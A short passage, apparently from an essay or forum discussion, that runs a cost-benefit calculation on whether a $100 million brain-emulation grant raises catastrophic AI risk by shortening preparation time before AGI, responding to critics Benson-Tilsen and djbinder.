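Both critics may be right, but about different projects. A grant that shortens the path to emulation by only nine days probably won't teach AI developers much either. Benson-Tilsen worried most about a project that made serious progress.

But even 0.8 days matters compared with the benefit djbinder calculated. Suppose each additional year of preparation before AGI lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days, or 0.21 percent of a year, then adds 0.0021 percentage points of risk. The same $100 million removes only 0.0003 percentage points by making emulations available sooner, so it does seven times as much harm as good. By djbinder's own figures, the grant would increase the risk if a year of preparation lowers it by more than about 0.14 percentage points.
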